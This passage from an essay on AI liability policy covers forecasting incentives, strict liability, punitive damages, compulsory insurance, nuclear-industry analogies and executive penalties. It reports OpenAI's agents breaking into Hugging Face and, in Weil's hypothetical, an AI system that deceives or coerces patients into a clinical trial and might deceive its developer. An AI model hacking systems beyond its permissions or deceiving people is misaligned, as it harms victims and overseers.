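Governments and companies also rely on people who predict how fast AI will advance. Taleb and Sandis would judge forecasters by their investments rather than their opinions. They note that people take more risk after seeing a numerical prediction, and they think it is unethical to draw others into risks without sharing the losses.

An adviser's investments in AI are both evidence of his sincerity and a source of bias. If he predicts rapid progress and has put his savings into AI companies, he probably believes what he says. He also profits if he persuades other investors. An adviser without such investments has less reason to mislead anyone, but he also loses less if he is wrong.

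Scoring forecasts in public gives the forecaster a stake in accuracy. Suppose someone believes that a model has a 70% chance of passing a test by December. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, her expected score is 0.42 if she says 70%, 0.5 if she says 50% and 0.6 if she claims to be certain it will pass. She therefore does best, on average, by reporting what she believes, whichever outcome she would prefer. This incentive is weaker if only the top scorer wins a prize, because an extreme forecast may then give her the best chance of winning.

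In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records in earlier forecasting contests. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he still greatly underestimated results on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. He had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

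The company leaders had the most money at stake and made the smallest errors, which fits Taleb's argument, but they also knew about models that the public had not seen. Predictions of rapid progress help them raise money, so they might have made the same predictions if progress had been slow, and then they would have come last. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress is not enough to distinguish good judgment from habitual optimism, just as a few good years are not enough to show whether a fund manager is skilled.

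Nobody is known to have lost a job or a title over these errors, and a low score removes a forecaster only if readers stop listening. The questions were also about revenue and test results, which are known within months. Someone who predicts both well may still be a poor judge of whether an AI system will cause a disaster. Still, Todd included his own mistake, and for the questions it covers, a public score lets readers compare advisers without knowing what they own.

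## Could law and insurance give AI developers more to lose?

Evaluators can warn the public that a developer is taking a large risk, but they can't make the developer bear more of the loss, as several proposals would. That idea gained support from both Democrats and Republicans after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Around the end of September 2026, senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

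### Liability without proof of carelessness

Kahn explains that many places apply strict liability to anyone who keeps a tiger, so even a careful owner must pay for the harm it does. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American law already has a form of strict liability that would suit advanced AI. It covers "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

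The liability rule matters most when the only safe option is not to release a model. Suppose a model would earn its developer $40 million but has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, even with every reasonable safeguard. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would owe nothing, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, a developer with $1 billion to lose would expect to pay $100 million and would keep the model back. Law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that current American law doesn't count leaving a system unbuilt as a reasonable precaution.

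Ryan Calo, another law professor, doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers if judges see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence while standards of care are still unsettled. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. A new European Union directive on defective products, which applies from December 9, 2026, will make claims over commercial AI software easier.

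Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open models, and might push AI companies into their customers' business.

Liability could fail because several parties often contribute to the harm. A developer may make the model, a cloud company may host it, a business may turn it into an agent, and a user may give the agent a task. Weil proposes a rule, already used in many American states, that lets a victim collect the whole award from any responsible party. That party can then recover shares from the others. The rule helps only if at least one of them can pay.

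Anyone can download and modify an open model, and its developer can't monitor every copy or recall the model. Strict liability might stop a cautious company from releasing one, but not a developer the courts can't reach. It could also stop a release that does more good than harm. Suppose an open model is worth $100 million to its users, causes $30 million of harm to other people and earns its developer $10 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $20 million. The European directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects such releases but leaves some victims with nobody to pay them.

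The third drawback is that a developer that pays for every misuse will want to control how people use its model. The developer might, for example, stop selling access to a medical software company and launch its own medical product. Customers could instead agree by contract to repay the developer for harm they cause, but a small customer may not be able to afford that. Closer control might make the product safer, but it would also give a few companies control of more of the economy.

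### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Strict liability alone can't make developers pay for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue or damages too large to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for such risks earlier, when a system does smaller harm that could have been much worse. Courts would do this by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

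Courts already have a reason to scale up damages when most harm goes unpunished. Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* gives the example of defective bolts that cause accidents but go unrecognized as the cause four times out of five. If each accident does $1 million of harm, the manufacturer bears the full cost only if it pays $5 million for each accident traced to the bolts. Weil extends this reasoning to harm that has not occurred. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the people who released the system could not have been confident that it would stay limited.

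In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's punitive damages:

punitive damages = N × (victim's harm ÷ all payable harm) × (victim's elasticity ÷ average elasticity)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to pay for. Elasticity measures how far preventing the victim's injury would also prevent a disaster. Elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

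Suppose a system has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, and a court values each life at $10 million. N is then $1 billion. The system also does $50 million of ordinary harm to two groups of people.

| | Patients the system deceived | Customers it billed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $10 million | $40 million |
| Elasticity | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Punitive damages | $800 million | $200 million |

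The harm-weighted average elasticity is 0.2. The patients suffered a fifth of the harm but receive four-fifths of the punitive damages, because a system that deceives patients may also deceive its developer about something worse. A safeguard that halved the risk of disaster would save the developer $500 million in expected punitive damages, even if it did nothing for the customers.

One difficulty is that nobody knows how likely the disaster was. Weil replies, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that any program to reduce AI risk must rest at least implicitly on such an estimate. In an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he adds that juries don't have to be precise, as long as they don't consistently guess too high or too low. Both replies are fair, but an estimate good enough for planning may not be good enough to justify an $800 million award.

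American law would also have to change. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that might have happened. The Constitution also limits their size, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be acceptable. The deceived patients would receive an award 80 times their compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the changes, but a legislature can't remove a constitutional limit.

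The formula works best for small risks. If each of 8.2 billion lives is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $82 billion. A company worth $500 billion could pay that, but it couldn't pay for a risk above about one in 164,000. Above that level, punitive damages are subject to the same judgment-proof problem they were meant to solve.

Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the danger of a large one. Weil recognizes this problem and relies on the elasticity term to limit it. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, he concedes that liability has trouble with disasters that give no warning. He also concedes that it would be neither fair nor practical to make the company that moves first pay for the race it starts.

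### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their systems gain dangerous abilities. A developer could then train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it. This could restrain a developer who sincerely sees no danger, because the insurer has its own money at stake and gets no share of the profits.

The insurer's stake is also limited. Weil told Filan that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but an insurer with a $10 billion policy expects to lose only $10 million and may base its price on that smaller figure. Requiring full coverage would amount to a ban, because no insurer would offer it.

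The American nuclear industry faced the same problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims. An accident that caused $5.5 billion in damage would cost the owner of each reactor about $53 million, even if its own reactor was safe.

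The cap does reduce owners' skin in the game. Without it, an owner with $20 billion of assets could lose all of them, but under the Act it pays the same share as owners who did nothing wrong. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the limit was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, but this figure depends on the chance of a very large accident, and the record is too short to establish that chance.

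Reactor owners still have a strong reason to be careful, because an accident usually destroys the reactor. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. Cleaning it up cost about $1 billion, which the owner shared with insurers, customers, other utilities and governments. An AI developer whose model helped someone cut off a city's power would still have the model and its computers. The same cap would therefore remove a larger share of what an AI developer could lose.

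Abolishing the cap wouldn't guarantee payment either. Japan sets no limit on a reactor owner's liability, but after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 the owner couldn't pay. The government kept the company in business and took control of it. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion.

Under Price-Anderson, each nuclear plant owner loses money if another has an accident, and AI policy could copy this feature without the cap. The Three Mile Island accident showed the industry that one bad operator could also turn the public against all of them. Within nine months, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the results when setting premiums.

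A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and almost none by 2000. The federal regulator tightened its rules in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to peer review. One case suggests that INPO needed the regulator. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report, and the company's president resigned.

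### A mutual insurer for AI

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose that AI developers jointly own an insurer that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped for the task, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, rather than in expert investigations. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance and safety standards for AI agents, so they stand to gain if governments and developers come to rely on insurance. The company also gives them some skin in the game if their methods fail.

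The oldest American mutual insurer, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, covered houses against fire. Members of a mutual insurer share losses, which can make each one less careful. Suppose five AI developers share all claims equally, and one can save $100 million by dropping a safeguard. Dropping it adds a 1% chance of a $20 billion loss, or $200 million on average. The developer bears only $40 million of that, so it drops the safeguard. The other four bear the remaining $160 million, so they have good reason to inspect its work. The insurer must also be able to charge it more or expel it.

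Five competitors may also be too few. They use similar methods, so the same flaw could harm them all at once, and they may not want rivals' engineers to see their research. They could agree to be lenient with each other, although leniency would cost them money whenever it led to a claim. Expulsion would matter little if a developer could keep operating without insurance, so the plan probably needs a law requiring coverage.

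Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a simpler arrangement that resembles the second layer of Price-Anderson. If one developer couldn't pay for a disaster, its rivals would have to cover the rest, with riskier developers paying more under a formula based on measures such as computing power and revenue. Computing power is easy to count but may be a poor measure of danger, since a company could use a lot of it and still be unusually careful. The arrangement would make developers care about each other's safety, but a careful company might reasonably object to paying for a reckless one it had no power to stop.

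### Making executives pay

All these proposals would make the company pay first, and by then its executives may already have sold their shares. Tsetis wants personal consequences for executives who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He argues that personal exposure makes leaders worry about risks that a checklist of tests leaves out.

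The New England bankers who could lose their household wealth ran safer banks. But a rule that punishes only those who knew of a danger gives executives a reason not to find out about it. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, deals with this by giving each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities in advance. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, and the bank is not allowed to pay the fine.

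In 2018, regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and the bank cut his bonus by £500,000. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer at TSB, £81,620 over a computer failure that shut many customers out of their accounts. TSB itself paid £48.65 million in fines. The penalties on individuals are small and few. Another British law allows up to seven years in prison for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, but prosecutors are not known to have used it.

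In a 2020 review by one of the regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving behaviour. That is encouraging, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. Because the regime covered all British banks at the same time, no study has tested its effects as well as research using the marriage laws tested the effects of liability on New England's bankers.

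Companies can also hold back part of an executive's pay for several years and reclaim it if harm comes to light. The American bank Wells Fargo took back or cancelled about $69 million of its former chief executive's pay after staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. A similar rule at Character.AI could have held back part of the founders' money when they returned to Google. The amount forfeited should increase with the harm, because executives who would lose everything after a minor accident have no further reason to avoid a catastrophe.

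British regulators used to make senior bankers wait for part of their bonuses, sometimes for seven years or more, but in 2025 they shortened the wait to four years, partly to help British banks compete for staff. AI developers compete for staff even more fiercely, so a company that delayed pay when its rivals didn't might lose its best people. A rule for all developers would avoid this, at least within one country.

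### Two plans for legislation

The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would increase fines and let the government stop a dangerous model. Members of both parties introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains these penalties:

| What the developer does | Maximum penalty |
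|---|---|
| Operates without a current registration | $10,000 a day |
| Breaks its own safety framework, or fails to report a serious incident | $1 million per violation per day |
| Denies a required outside verifier access | $1 million per violation per day |
| Defies an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model | $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully directs it |
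| Causes a catastrophe without breaking these rules | None under the bill |

Because the fine is charged daily, defying one emergency order for a year would cost a developer $3.65 billion, and its executives could go to prison. The commerce secretary could issue such an order if a model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The order would last 45 days at first, and the secretary could follow it with renewable 90-day orders. Losing the use of its best model for that long would probably cost a developer far more than the fines for poor reporting.

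The bill neither requires developers to compensate victims nor caps what they owe. It would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Victims could still sue under generally applicable laws, which the bill would leave in place.

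The bill limits the liability of the licensed organizations that would verify the largest developers' safety. Victims could sue a verifier only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. But a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it showed that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to look hard for faults, and perhaps to recommend every remedy they can think of. Each developer would choose its own verifier, as Gujarat's factories once did, but the government could order a second assessment. A developer would have to report how it planned to respond to the recommendations. The bill sets no fine for leaving a fault unrepaired, though later regulations could require repairs.

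In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company produces such a model every six months, the wait would take up a third to half of each cycle. Under these measures, a developer would mainly lose time and some control over its own research. None of them would cap its liability or increase what it owes victims.

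David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic could easily afford a safety rule that costs $50 million a year, but the same rule could stop a small competitor from growing. The charge deserves attention because Anthropic would help to shape the rules. But delaying the use of stronger models would hurt the leading companies most, and a government with the power to block training could use it against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act is less open to this charge because its verification rules apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

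### Where Taleb would object

Taleb shares some of Sacks's suspicion. In *Skin in the Game*, he prefers lawsuits to regulation as a way to protect people from powerful companies, because regulation gives power to officials and their friends. He would probably like strict liability, and perhaps a mutual insurer whose members made their own rules. He would be more doubtful about a commerce secretary who can halt a model but loses little by halting the wrong one.

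Some of Sacks's allies present liability as a reason not to regulate at all. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, supports making them pay for damage but argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that liability is pointless without suitable regulation. Weil also accepts some regulation, provided the law states clearly that regulation doesn't replace the right to sue. Taleb himself makes an exception for regulation where people can't sue effectively, which is clearly true of the worst AI disasters. A lawsuit can't begin until somebody has suffered harm, but an emergency order could prevent the harm.

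Taleb's preference for small units is harder to apply to AI. A small bank can lose only a small amount of money, but a small company with a powerful AI model might do as much damage as a large one. Splitting a developer worth $500 billion into ten would leave each company with about $50 billion to lose, and each could keep a copy of the same model. Limiting what a model can do, or how many systems it can reach, would serve his purpose better than limiting the size of the company that owns it.
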